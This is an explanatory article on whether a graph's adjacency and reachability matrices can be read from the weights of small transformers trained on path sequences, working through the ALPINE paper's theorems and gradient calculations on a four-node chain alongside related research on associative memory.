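# Reading a Graph's Adjacency Matrix from Trained Neural Network Weights

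## Graphs, path sequences and the weights of a small transformer

The adjacency matrix of a graph is a table showing which nodes have edges between them. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, also consists largely of matrices, and training adjusts their entries, called weights or parameters. Since 2024, researchers have run a simple experiment in which they choose a graph, generate many routes through it, and train a small transformer to predict each route node by node. They then search the trained weights for the graph's adjacency matrix, to test whether the graph can be recovered from the parameters of a model that has learned to walk it.

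A model that produces correct routes might have memorised whole routes, a list of edges, or a spatial arrangement of the nodes that gives a direction to travel in, and many tests would not distinguish between these. With a small artificial graph, the experimenter can tell them apart by comparing the true adjacency matrix with the weights. Nobody has an equivalent table for the facts in a web-sized body of text.

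Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) present the experiment in *ALPINE* as a study of planning because they view many planning problems as finding a path. For example, a proof is a path from axioms to a theorem. Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks, can also be represented as a graph, which for four blocks has 73 nodes, one for each arrangement.

### The graph and its two tables

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. For example, a chain of four nodes has the edges 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. The graph's adjacency matrix, A, has a 1 in row i, column k if there is an edge from node i to node k, and a 0 otherwise.

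| A: from ↓ to → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reachability matrix, R, has a 1 in row t, column k when some path leads from node k to node t. Its rows correspond to destinations, unlike the rows of A, which correspond to starting nodes.

| R: target ↓ from → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
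| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s on the diagonal of R mean that every node reaches itself, by a path with no steps. Wang and colleagues' hand-written path-finding algorithm relies on them. Given a current node i and a target t, it lists every node k for which A(i,k) = 1 and R(t,k) = 1, moves to one of these at random, and repeats until it reaches t. Without a 1 at R(t,t), the list would never include t, so the algorithm could not take the last step.

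On the chain, R isn't needed to choose the next node, since no node has more than one outgoing edge. If we add a fifth node and an edge 2→5 leading to a dead end, row 2 of A has two 1s, so nodes 3 and 5 are both legal moves from node 2. A walker heading for node 4 then needs row 4 of R, which has a 1 under node 3 and a 0 under node 5, to choose the useful move.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a single-layer transformer can simulate this procedure almost without error, with A in one part of its weights and R in another, if its internal vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. The proof shows that such weights can exist, but it doesn't show whether training produces them.

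### Path sequences as training data

Each training example in *ALPINE* has the form "s t s a b c t". It lists the source node s, the target node t, and then the full path, which starts with s again and ends at t. A line break ends the sequence. On the chain, the route from 1 to 4 is written "1 4 1 2 3 4". Because the target comes before the path, the model can use it when choosing each next node.

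The opening of a sequence can put two nodes next to each other that share no edge. In "1 4 1 2 3 4", a 4 follows a 1 and a 1 follows a 4, but the graph has neither edge. Wang and colleagues therefore count neighbouring tokens only from the third position onwards when they define the observed adjacency matrix, the part of A that the training sequences contain.

In testing, the model receives only "s t" for a source and target that were not paired in training, and it must write the rest. An answer is correct if it has the right syntax and every step follows a real edge to the target. It need not be the shortest path or match a stored answer. Suppose the training set for the chain contains "1 3 1 2 3" and "2 4 2 3 4" but no path from 1 to 4. The model then cannot complete the prompt "1 4" by recalling a whole training sequence, although each of the three edges it needs appears in the training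 set.

Other experiments present edges more directly. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) include examples in which the prompt is one node and the answer is an adjacent node, and for their large graphs they include each edge in both directions. By design, this training data covers every edge, whereas path data includes only the edges that some training path crosses. The two kinds of experiment therefore give a model different chances to store the graph.

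### The parts of the model

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes. In these experiments, each node has its own token, as does the line break. The model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of d numbers learned during training, and adds another vector for the token's position in the sequence. The simplest embedding is one-hot, where node 2 of four becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

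Attention carries information from one position to another. At each position, the model gives that position and each earlier one a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by the value matrix and averages the results, weighted by the shares. For path-finding, the relevant position is the second, which holds the target node. If that position receives the whole share, the output of attention depends only on the target node.

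The model adds this output to the vector of the current token, so the sum contains information about both the current node and the target. A feed-forward layer then takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model adds the layer's output to its input, and a final output matrix converts the sum into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

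Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the current node is node 1 of the chain, and the model gives a logit of 2 to node 2 and 0 to each of the other three nodes (ignoring the line break). Node 2 gets a probability of e²/(e² + 3), about 0.71, and the others get about 0.10 each. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is node 2, the loss is 0.34, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives the four nodes equal probability.

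Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss over the training data, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. No step refers to a graph, and the loss depends only on the model's predictions. If a table of edges forms in the weights, it does so because it helps the model predict the next node. *ALPINE*'s simplified one-layer transformer makes it possible to follow this process one weight-matrix entry at a time.

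### A matrix that works as a lookup table

How would a matrix store edges in the first place? The usual answer is associative memory. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of node u, as a column of numbers. The outer product Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row a, column b is the a-th number in Φ(u) times the b-th number in Φ(v). An associative memory adds up one such matrix for every edge:

W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, over all edges u→v.

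The score Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v) tests whether the memory contains the edge u→v. It equals the sum of (Φ(u)·Φ(a)) × (Φ(b)·Φ(v)) over all stored edges a→b. If all embeddings have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different ones is zero, every term is zero except the one with a = u and b = v. The score is therefore 1 if u→v is stored and 0 otherwise.

With one-hot embeddings, each outer product is all zeros except for a 1 in row u, column v. The three outer products for the chain sum to the matrix A printed above.

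Other orthogonal embeddings work equally well as memory but look quite different. Give the four nodes these vectors:

- Φ(1) = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- Φ(2) = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- Φ(3) = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- Φ(4) = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The same three edges now add up to the following matrix, shown multiplied by 4 to avoid fractions.

| 4W | col. 1 | col. 2 | col. 3 | col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
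| row 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| row 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

None of the sixteen entries of W is zero, and the chain is hard to see in them. Yet Φ(1)ᵀW equals Φ(2)ᵀ exactly, so W still encodes the edge 1→2. If P is the matrix whose rows are the node embeddings, then W = PᵀAP and A = PWPᵀ. This is what Noroozizadeh and colleagues mean when they describe the stored table as an adjacency matrix "up to a rotation". The rows and columns of W correspond to coordinates of the embedding space, and only projecting W with P gives a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to nodes.

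The weights may therefore encode the edges even if a raw plot of a trained matrix looks like noise. To look for the edges, researchers compute a weight readout. They pass each node's embedding through the trained matrices and score the result against every node. This gives a table with one row and one column per node, which they can compare with the adjacency matrix A.

Node embeddings cannot all be orthogonal when there are more nodes than dimensions. Random vectors are a fair substitute, since in d dimensions two of them typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, or about 0.09 for the embedding size of 120 that *ALPINE* uses. Non-edges then score close to zero rather than exactly zero, and the errors grow gradually as the memory stores more edges. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites analyses with random Gaussian embeddings in which the number of stored associations exceeds the embedding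 dimension.

The score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) depends on both the embeddings and W, so finding A in a readout shows that the trained parameters jointly contain the graph, but not which of them contain it. If W were the identity matrix, for example, the score would still be high for neighbours whose embeddings pointed the same way, which is roughly the arrangement that Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory.

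An early version of the lookup table appears in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969), which offered an alternative to the hologram, then a popular model of memory in the brain. The device is a grid of input and output lines with a switch at every crossing. Storing a pair turns on the switches where active lines meet. If each node of a graph has one input line and one output line, and each edge is stored as a pair, the switches that are on form the graph's adjacency matrix. Kohonen (1972) described the device as resting on a "switching matrix". His own version replaced the switches with the sum of the outer products of each key vector and its data vector.

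Hopfield (1982) used the sum differently in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, to build a network that recovers an entire memory from any sufficiently large part of it. The network pairs each stored pattern with itself, which makes the weights symmetric. A one-way edge such as 1→2 pairs two different vectors, so a matrix that stores it generally cannot be symmetric.

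In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to transformers. They trained a small model on artificial text in which some tokens followed fixed bigram statistics (how often one token directly follows another) and others followed statistics specific to each sequence, and they treated the trained matrices as weighted sums of outer products. For path data, a bigram table is close to a weighted adjacency matrix because, apart from the two-token opening, one node follows another only where there is an edge. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a similar result for ordinary training, where a bigram table dominates the output matrix early in training. These results gave good reason to expect edges somewhere in the weights.

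It was less clear which weights to look in. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two rival hypotheses, one that transformers store what they have memorised in the feed-forward layers and the other that they store it in attention. The construction in *ALPINE* uses both, storing A in the feed-forward layer and R in the value matrix.

### Weights, activations and prompts

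A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, change with each prompt. Researchers often study a model by probing its activations. They run the model on many inputs, collect the vectors at some layer, and fit a simple classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether two nodes are adjacent.

A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer for those inputs. It does not show which matrix supplied the information, and because the probe has its own parameters, it may compute part of the result itself. A weight readout needs no prompts or fitted classifier. Despite its name, the "memory recall probe" used by Bietti and colleagues is a weight readout. It multiplies embeddings by a matrix and checks whether the right partner gets the highest score.

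It also matters whether the model memorises the graph during training (in-weights), as in all the path experiments described so far, or receives it in the prompt (in-context). *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies the in-context case. Its models receive the adjacency matrix of a different random graph each time and must output which nodes are connected. Such a model can usefully store only a general method, such as multiplying the input matrix by itself to find longer and longer connections. Ye and colleagues found that the trained weights of their simplified model came close to a form that treats all nodes alike, however they are numbered, and therefore cannot contain the edges of any particular graph.

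Results from one setting may not hold in the other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied graphs made of many equal-length paths branching out from one root. The task is to name the route from the root to a given leaf. When the graph is given in the prompt, models trained on next-token prediction fail at this even on tiny graphs. But models that had memorised a single such graph in their weights, with thousands of nodes, found routes to leaves held out from path training.

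## Why gradient descent should write edges into a weight matrix

*ALPINE* proves in Theorem 2 that a transformer can store A and R in its weights. Theorem 3 shows which way gradient descent moves each weight of a much simpler model, given the paths in the training set.

### A transformer built by hand

Both theorems refer back to the hand-written path-finding algorithm, which moves from the current node i to a random node k for which A(i,k) = 1 and R(j,k) = 1, where j is the target. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues construct a transformer with one layer, one attention head and an embedding size of |V| + 2, where |V| is the number of nodes. The first |V| + 1 coordinates of each vector are a one-hot code for the token (one coordinate per node, plus one for the line break). The last coordinate is a marker, equal to a large number c₀ at the second position, where the target sits, and to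 zero at every other position. The model then chooses a next node in four steps:

1. Attention picks out the target. The second position gets an attention score of at least c₀ and every other position gets zero, so the second position's share approaches 1 as c₀ grows.
2. The value matrix contains R multiplied by a large number c. The target's one-hot code selects row j, giving c times row j of R, and the model adds the one-hot code of the current node i.
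3. The first half of the feed-forward layer recovers the current node from this mixture. Node i can reach j, so its entry is c + 1, while every other entry is c or 0. Subtracting c everywhere and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves a 1 at node i and zeros elsewhere.
4. The second half of the feed-forward layer contains A multiplied by c, so it outputs c times row i of A. The model adds this to the vector from step 2.

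The final score of node k is c·A(i,k) + c·R(j,k), plus 1 if k is the current node. In the chain with the dead-end edge 2→5, suppose the model is at node 2 and its target is node 4. Row 2 of A is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and row 4 of R is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), so nodes 1 to 5 score c, c + 1, 2c, c and c. With c = 10, softmax gives node 3 a probability of 99.97%. Adding the two rows works as a logical "and" because exponentiation turns a gap of about c into a factor of about e^c.

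Wrong steps can thus be made arbitrarily rare, but a random walk through a graph with cycles might still take a long time to reach the target. Wang and colleagues note that from any node, the walk has at least a 1 in |V|^|V| chance of reaching the target within the next |V| nodes, so after enough steps the chance that it has not arrived falls below any chosen threshold. This leads to Theorem 2: for every ε > 0, some transformer of this size generates a valid path for every valid source-target pair with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof only sketches how to handle the two moves the algorithm doesn't cover, repeating the source after "s t" and ending the line at the target.

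Anyone who sets these weights must already know A and R. A model in training has only sequences to go on.

### Observed adjacency and observed reachability

Number the tokens of a training sequence u₁, u₂, …, u_N, so that u₂ is the target and the path starts at u₃. Wang and colleagues define two tables of what a training set contains:

- **Observed adjacency:** A_obs(i,k) = 1 if some sequence has u_n = i and u_(n+1) = k at a position n between 3 and N − 1. Otherwise the entry is 0.
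- **Observed reachability:** R_obs(j,k) = 1 if some sequence has u₂ = j and u_n = k at a position n between 4 and N. Otherwise the entry is 0.

Because the second definition starts at position 4, it does not count the source of a path. A path from s to j shows that s reaches j, but it does not by itself set R_obs(j,s) to 1. That entry is 1 only if s appears at position 4 or later in some path to j. This matches what the model has to predict, since the nodes from position 4 onwards are the correct answers to next-node predictions with target j, and the source is never one of them.

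Suppose the training set for the four-node chain consists of its three one-edge sequences, "1 2 1 2", "2 3 2 3" and "3 4 3 4", plus the longer "1 3 1 2 3". Every edge appears, so A_obs equals A. The reachability matrix R has ten 1s, but R_obs has only four:

| R_obs: target ↓ from → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

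Column 1 would stay empty whatever the training set, because no edge leads into node 1. This is harmless, since no route ever requires a move to node 1. The zeros at (4,2) and (4,3) do lose information, and the single sequence "1 4 1 2 3 4" would have filled both. Without it, the reachability of node 4 from node 2 is transitive, meaning it can be inferred only by joining the edges 2→3 and 3→4, which come from different sequences.

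### The simplified transformer

The transformer of Theorem 3 is much smaller than a standard one, so that the effect of each training sequence on each weight can be calculated on paper. Its assumptions are:

- The model has one layer and one attention head.
- Every position gives its whole attention to the second token, the target. Wang and colleagues impose this by hand, and training cannot change it.
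- Positional embeddings are zero.
- The model has no layer normalisation, a rescaling of vectors that standard transformers apply before each component.
- The feed-forward layer is a single matrix, W^M, with no bias and no replacement of negative numbers by zero.
- The feed-forward layer receives the token embeddings directly instead of the output of attention. The model adds the outputs of the two components and leaves out the usual extra copy of the input.
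- The token embeddings and the output matrix are both identity matrices, so the embedding size equals the vocabulary size.
- The loss covers only predictions of the next node on the path.

The only trainable parts left are W^M and the value matrix W^V. Since the embeddings are one-hot, multiplying a token's embedding by a matrix selects one row. The current node i selects row i of W^M. Attention passes on the embedding of the target j, which selects row j of W^V. The output matrix changes nothing, so the logit of node k is

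logit(k) = W^M(i,k) + W^V(j,k).

This has the same form as the score in the hand-built transformer, with W^M in place of A and W^V in place of R. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) start from the same expression to study a different training objective.

The sum also restricts the model. A model with a separate score for every combination of current node, target and next node could treat each combination independently. Here, a change to W^M(i,k) affects the move from i to k for every target, and a change to W^V(j,k) affects moves to k from every current node. What the model learns from one combination therefore carries over to others, including combinations that never occurred in training.

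### From counts to gradients

The loss depends on the training set only through counts. Let N(i,j,k) be the number of times that the current node is i, the target is j and the next node is k, and let N(i,j) be the sum of these counts over all k. Write p(k | i,j) for the probability that the model gives to node k. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of −N(i,j,k) log p(k | i,j) over all combinations. Putting in the softmax formula gives

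L = −Σ N(i,j,k) [W^M(i,k) + W^V(j,k)] + Σ N(i,j) log Σ_m exp(W^M(i,m) + W^V(j,m)).

The entry W^M(i,k) appears once in the first part for each recorded move from i to k. In the second part, differentiating the logarithm with respect to it gives p(k | i,j). The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂W^M(i,k) = Σ_j N(i,j) p(k | i,j) − Σ_j N(i,j,k).

The first term is the expected number of moves from i to k in the training set under the model's probabilities, and the second is the actual number. Gradient descent therefore raises W^M(i,k) when the model predicts too few of these moves and lowers it when the model predicts too many. The formula for W^V(j,k) is the same, except that the sums are over current nodes i instead of targets j.

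*Birth of a Transformer* contains a more general form of this result, which applies to a matrix between any fixed input and output embeddings, not only one-hot ones. The gradient is a sum of outer products of embedding pairs, each weighted by predicted minus observed probability, so gradient descent builds a weighted associative memory.

Theorem 3 sorts the entries of W^M into three cases.

If node i never occurs as a current node followed by a next node, both gradient terms are zero whatever the weights, so the whole row W^M(i,·) keeps its initial values.

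If i occurs as a current node but k never comes next, the count of observed moves from i to k is zero. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the gradient is always positive and every training step lowers the entry. The steps shrink as p(k | i,j) shrinks.

If k follows i at least once, the gradient for W^M(i,k) becomes negative when the entry is low enough, so gradient descent raises it. This happens because, with the other weights held fixed, the model's expected number of moves from i to k approaches zero as the entry falls towards minus infinity, and so drops below the observed number.

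An entry of W^M is bounded below exactly when the corresponding entry of A_obs is 1. Entry (j,k) of W^V is bounded below exactly when k comes next at least once with j as the target, which is equivalent to R_obs(j,k) = 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that training tends to give observed edges higher weights than non-edges in W^M, and observed reachable pairs higher weights than all other pairs in W^V. They checked this on three training sets drawn from one ten-node graph.

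The floor does not guarantee that the weight of an observed edge rises. Suppose that node i has ten recorded moves in a four-node graph, and only one of them goes to node k. At zero weights, the model predicts 2.5 moves to k, so the gradient is +1.5 and the weight of this real edge falls at first. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on Blocksworld in which some edges present in the training data, especially rare ones, had only weak weights after training.

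### The chain, one gradient at a time

The four training sequences for the chain contain five next-node predictions. "1 2 1 2" gives N(1,2,2) = 1, and "3 4 3 4" gives N(3,4,4) = 1. The path in "1 3 1 2 3" has two moves. The first gives N(1,3,2) = 1, and the second adds one to N(2,3,3). "2 3 2 3" adds one more, so N(2,3,3) = 2. All other counts are zero.

If every weight is zero and we ignore the line break, the model gives each of the four nodes a probability of 1/4. Node 1 is the current node twice, so the model expects half a move from node 1 to each node. The training set has two moves from node 1 to node 2, and the gradient of W^M(1,2) is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The full table for W^M is:

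| Gradient of W^M: current ↓ next → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent raises the weights where the gradient is negative, and these positions are exactly the 1s of the adjacency matrix. After one step, the three edges are the only positive entries in W^M. Node 4 has no outgoing edge, so it never has a next node and row 4 receives no training signal. Its entries stay at zero, which is higher than every non-edge entry in the other rows. A zero in W^M can therefore mean that a pair of nodes received no training signal, and edges are easier to identify by comparing entries within a row than by applying one cut-off to the whole matrix.

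The same calculation for W^V gives:

| Gradient of W^V: target ↓ next → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Here the negative gradient entries match R_obs. Node 3 is the target in three predictions, and the probabilities the model assigns to node 2 in those predictions sum to 0.75. The training set contains one such move to node 2, from "1 3 1 2 3", so the gradient of W^V(3,2) is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The gradient of W^V(4,2) is +0.25, so gradient descent lowers that entry even though node 2 reaches node 4.

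Only one prediction has node 4 as its target, and it comes from "3 4 3 4". The current node is 3 and the right answer is 4, so any probability on node 2 is a mistake. This is because no edge runs from 3 to 2, regardless of whether node 2 reaches node 4. But the logit of node 2 contains both W^M(3,2) and W^V(4,2), so gradient descent lowers both. No later step can reverse this, since no training path to node 4 passes through node 2. The decrease does slow down, and after one step with a learning rate of 1, the gradient of W^V(4,2) is about +0.10.

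On this chain, the model can still succeed after that one step, even on the prompt "1 4", which is not among the training pairs. The logits for the first move are −0.75, 1.25, −0.75 and 0.25, so node 2 gets a probability of 0.61 and node 4, the next most likely, gets 0.22. From node 2 the most likely move is to node 3, and from there to node 4, so a model that always takes the most likely node writes the whole route correctly. It does this using the edges in W^M, with almost no help from W^V, so a correct path does not prove that the model has learned which nodes reach the target.

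In the table for W^M, the two directions of an edge also change differently, since the same step that raises W^M(1,2) lowers W^M(2,1). In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace a known weakness of language models to this asymmetry. A model trained on "Tom is the parent of John" fails to infer that John is the child of Tom. Their proof for a one-matrix model uses fixed random embeddings in a high dimension, so the effect does not depend on one-hot vectors. For one-layer transformers, under some further assumptions, they also find that a model trained separately on A→B and B→C struggles to go directly from A to C, much as the chain's training set leaves W^V(4,2) low.

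### When the missing reachability matters

Now add the dead end 2→5 to the chain and train on the four one-edge sequences alone, again starting from zero. After one step with learning rate η, look at the model's choice at node 2 when the target is node 4:

| Next node | From W^M(2,·) | From W^V(4,·) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4η | −0.2η | −0.6η |
| 2 | −0.4η | −0.2η | −0.6η |
| 3 | +0.6η | −0.2η | +0.4η |
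| 4 | −0.4η | +0.8η | +0.4η |
| 5 | +0.6η | −0.2η | +0.4η |

Nodes 3, 4 and 5 tie. Node 3 is the correct next step, node 5 is a neighbour of node 2 that does not lead to the target, and node 4 is the target, to which node 2 has no edge. Wang and colleagues anticipate this kind of confusion. When no neighbour of the current node has an observed path to the target, the highest logits go either to neighbours or to nodes that the training paths connect with the target. More training would not separate nodes 3 and 5, because their counts as next nodes are identical and their logits therefore stay equal at every step. Adding the sequence "1 4 1 2 3 4" would separate them, because the gradient at zero weights would then be −0.2 for W^V(4,3) and +0.8 for W^V(4,5).

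Wang and colleagues argue that models fail to learn transitive reachability because learning it would raise the training loss. The loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training set, so a model does worse if it also gives probability to moves that never appear in training for that node and target. This is right when the graph offers several valid moves and the training paths use only some of them, but it does not explain what happens on the plain chain. There, the weights W^M = cA and W^V = cR, where R is the complete reachability matrix, bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero as c grows. These weights encode the fact that node 2 reaches node 4, but gradient descent from zero weights moves in the opposite direction.

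### Final values, attention and embeddings

Theorem 3 gives the signs of gradients at each moment of training, but not the final weights or how far apart they place edges and non-edges. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results "did not specify the nature of the solutions". They prove that if the logits can be any function of the current node i and target j, the optimal probability of next node k is N(i,j,k)/N(i,j). If a combination of i and j never occurs in training, any probabilities are optimal. In the simplified transformer, the shared rows of W^M and W^V determine the probabilities for these unseen combinations, which helps on the plain chain but hurts at the dead end.

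The closest result about the weights themselves comes from *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024), which covers models with fixed context vectors and a trained linear output layer. The simplified transformer fits this description if its context vector is the one-hot codes of the current node and target, placed end to end. Under two conditions on the data, both of which the chain meets, gradient descent brings the loss down to its lower bound. Among the next tokens seen in a given context, the differences between logits converge to the logarithms of the frequency ratios. But the logit gap between seen and unseen tokens keeps widening, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. The chain's edge weights therefore have no final values to recover, and their size depends partly on when training stopped. The split between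 the two matrices is also partly arbitrary, since only their sum affects the loss.

The theorem also assumes that attention rests on the target, so it does not explain how training produces that pattern. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from trained standard models, where almost all attention goes to the target token. Proofs about learned attention exist for the in-context setting. For example, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that training can give a two-layer transformer the attention weights for depth-first search, a method that follows one branch and backtracks when it fails.

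The assumption about embeddings most directly affects where the graph is stored. The token embeddings and the output matrix are fixed as identity matrices, so training can change only W^M and W^V. Finding edges in W^M therefore confirms the gradient calculation, but the graph stayed out of the embeddings because the model's design fixed them. A standard transformer learns its embeddings together with its other weights, and its logits depend on products of them all. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by moving two nodes' vectors closer together as well as by changing the matrix between them, and Theorem 3 does not predict how much it will do of each.

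## Comparing weight matrices across training sets with different coverage

The gradients of W^M and W^V depend on the training set only through counts of moves. If we keep the graph fixed and change which paths the model trains on, we can therefore predict which of the two matrices should change. Wang and colleagues tried this with the simplified transformer on a single ten-node graph, using three training sets:

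- D1 contains every path of length 1, which means one sequence for each edge.
- D2 contains every path of length 1 and 20% of the longer paths.
- D3 contains every possible path.

Wang and colleagues plotted the trained matrices next to the tables they should resemble according to the theory. W^M looked like the adjacency matrix after all three runs. W^V looked different after each run because it followed the observed reachability of that run's training set. They conclude that the W^V matrices "cannot deduce any non-observed reachabilities".

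### What changes between the sets

We can build the same three kinds of training set for the four-node chain 1→2→3→4. The chain has only three longer paths, so the version of D2 below adds one of them, "1 3 1 2 3".

| Training set | Sequences | Moves | 1s in A_obs | 1s in R_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D3 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The observed adjacency matrix is the same in every row of the table because D1 contains every edge and the other two sets include D1. Observed reachability grows from the diagonal alone to six entries, which are all the 1s in R outside the unused column of node 1.

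The experiment tests whether the edge table in W^M stays intact when the training set includes more and longer routes over the same edges, and whether W^V changes with the routes included. On the chain, no path to node 4 in D1 or D2 moves to node 1 or node 2, and the first step of gradient descent from zero weights lowers W^V(4,1) and W^V(4,2) by the same amount, 0.25 at a learning rate of 1. D3 contains the path from 1 to 4 through 2, and there the first step lowers W^V(4,1) by 1.5 and W^V(4,2) by only 0.5. W^V(4,2) ends up higher than W^V(4,1) only when the training set contains a path to node 4 through node 2.

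No run tests what happens to W^M when an edge is missing from the training data. There is only Theorem 3, which predicts that the missing edge's entry falls like a non-edge's, or keeps its initial value if the node has no recorded moves.

The sets also differ in how often their paths cross each edge. On the chain, D1 crosses each edge once, while D3 crosses 1→2 three times, 2→3 four times and 3→4 three times. If W^M had looked sharper after D3 than after D1, we couldn't have told whether the longer paths or the repeated edges were the cause.

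### How far the outcome was settled in advance

Much of the result follows from the gradient formula alone. For a given current node i, the expected moves and the actual moves to all possible next nodes each add up to the number of recorded moves out of i. The gradients in each row of W^M therefore sum to zero, so gradient descent redistributes weight within a row without changing the row's total.

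Suppose all weights start at zero. In every row with recorded moves, the entries for unrecorded moves fall at each step. The row's total stays at zero, so the entries for recorded moves must average above zero. As long as the training set contains every edge, the average weight of the edges in each such row therefore stays above that of the non-edges throughout training, whatever longer paths we add. By the same argument, for any target that occurs in training, every unobserved entry in W^V falls below zero and the observed entries average above zero.

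This argument assumes plain gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues don't report the optimiser or the starting weights for this experiment. Still, it would have been surprising if W^M had not resembled the adjacency matrix on average. The argument doesn't guarantee that every edge stands out, because the entry for a rare edge can fall while the average over all the edges in its row stays positive. The plots are useful mainly because they show that the individual edges were clear enough to see on this graph.

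### An edge table that D1 does not need

Every D1 sequence has the form "s t s t", so the next node is always the target, which the model has already read at the second position. A model could answer every training question by copying the node at that position, which is a complication for the D1 result that *ALPINE* doesn't discuss.

The simplified transformer can output the target node without W^M. If W^M is zero and W^V is c times the identity matrix, the target's logit is c and every other logit is 0. On a ten-node graph, the target then has probability e^c/(e^c + 9), which is 99.96% for c = 10, and the training loss approaches zero as c grows. These weights contain no information about the graph, so the model would give the target the same probability for two nodes with no edge between them.

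Gradient descent nevertheless writes the edges into W^M. For a sequence that crosses i→j, the logit of the right answer is W^M(i,j) + W^V(j,j). Raising either term by a given amount has exactly the same effect on the loss for that sequence, so both receive the same push. Starting from zero on a graph with n nodes, one step at learning rate η gives

W^M(i,k) = η (A(i,k) − d(i)/n),

where d(i) is the number of edges leaving node i. This is the adjacency matrix with each row's average subtracted. After a single step, the model has a perfect picture of the graph in its weights, for a task that requires no graph.

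If W^M were set to zero after training on D1, the model would still rank the correct node first in every training prediction. Only the diagonal of W^V contains observed pairs, and by the argument about row totals, each target that occurs in training has a positive diagonal entry and negative entries in the rest of its row. After training on D3, the same deletion would make at least two of the three predictions for target 4 wrong. A model with only W^V must give the same answer for target 4 at every current node, but the correct answers at nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 3 and 4.

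The two plots of W^M look alike, although the D1 model could do its training task without the matrix and the D3 model could not. Being able to read edges from W^M therefore shows that training stored edge information there, but not that the task requires it.

The redundant table can still affect predictions for prompts outside the training set. Given the prompt "1 4", a model that only copied the target node would jump from node 1 to node 4. The chain's D1 model, trained from zero weights, gives equal probability to that illegal jump and to the legal step to node 2, because W^V supports the jump and W^M supports the step.

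One way to prevent a model from copying the target is to leave the target out of the prompt. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers to name a successor of a node from that node alone. A model that succeeds at this must have stored the successors somewhere in its parameters. Their models got at least 99.9% of the answers right.

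### How strong the evidence is

Wang and colleagues show one plot of each matrix for each training set and compare the plots by eye ("Upon observation, it becomes evident"). They report no repeat runs with other random seeds, no error bars and no score for how well a matrix matches its table. They also don't give the number of edges or say how they chose the 20% of longer paths in D2.

Relying on a plot is less of a problem for the claim about W^M, because the bright cells of a ten-by-ten grid visibly match the edges, and there is an independent theoretical reason to expect them to. The claim that W^V shows no unobserved reachability is harder to establish this way. Unobserved but true pairs could tend to score slightly higher than impossible ones, and that difference could be too faint to see in a plot but clear in an average.

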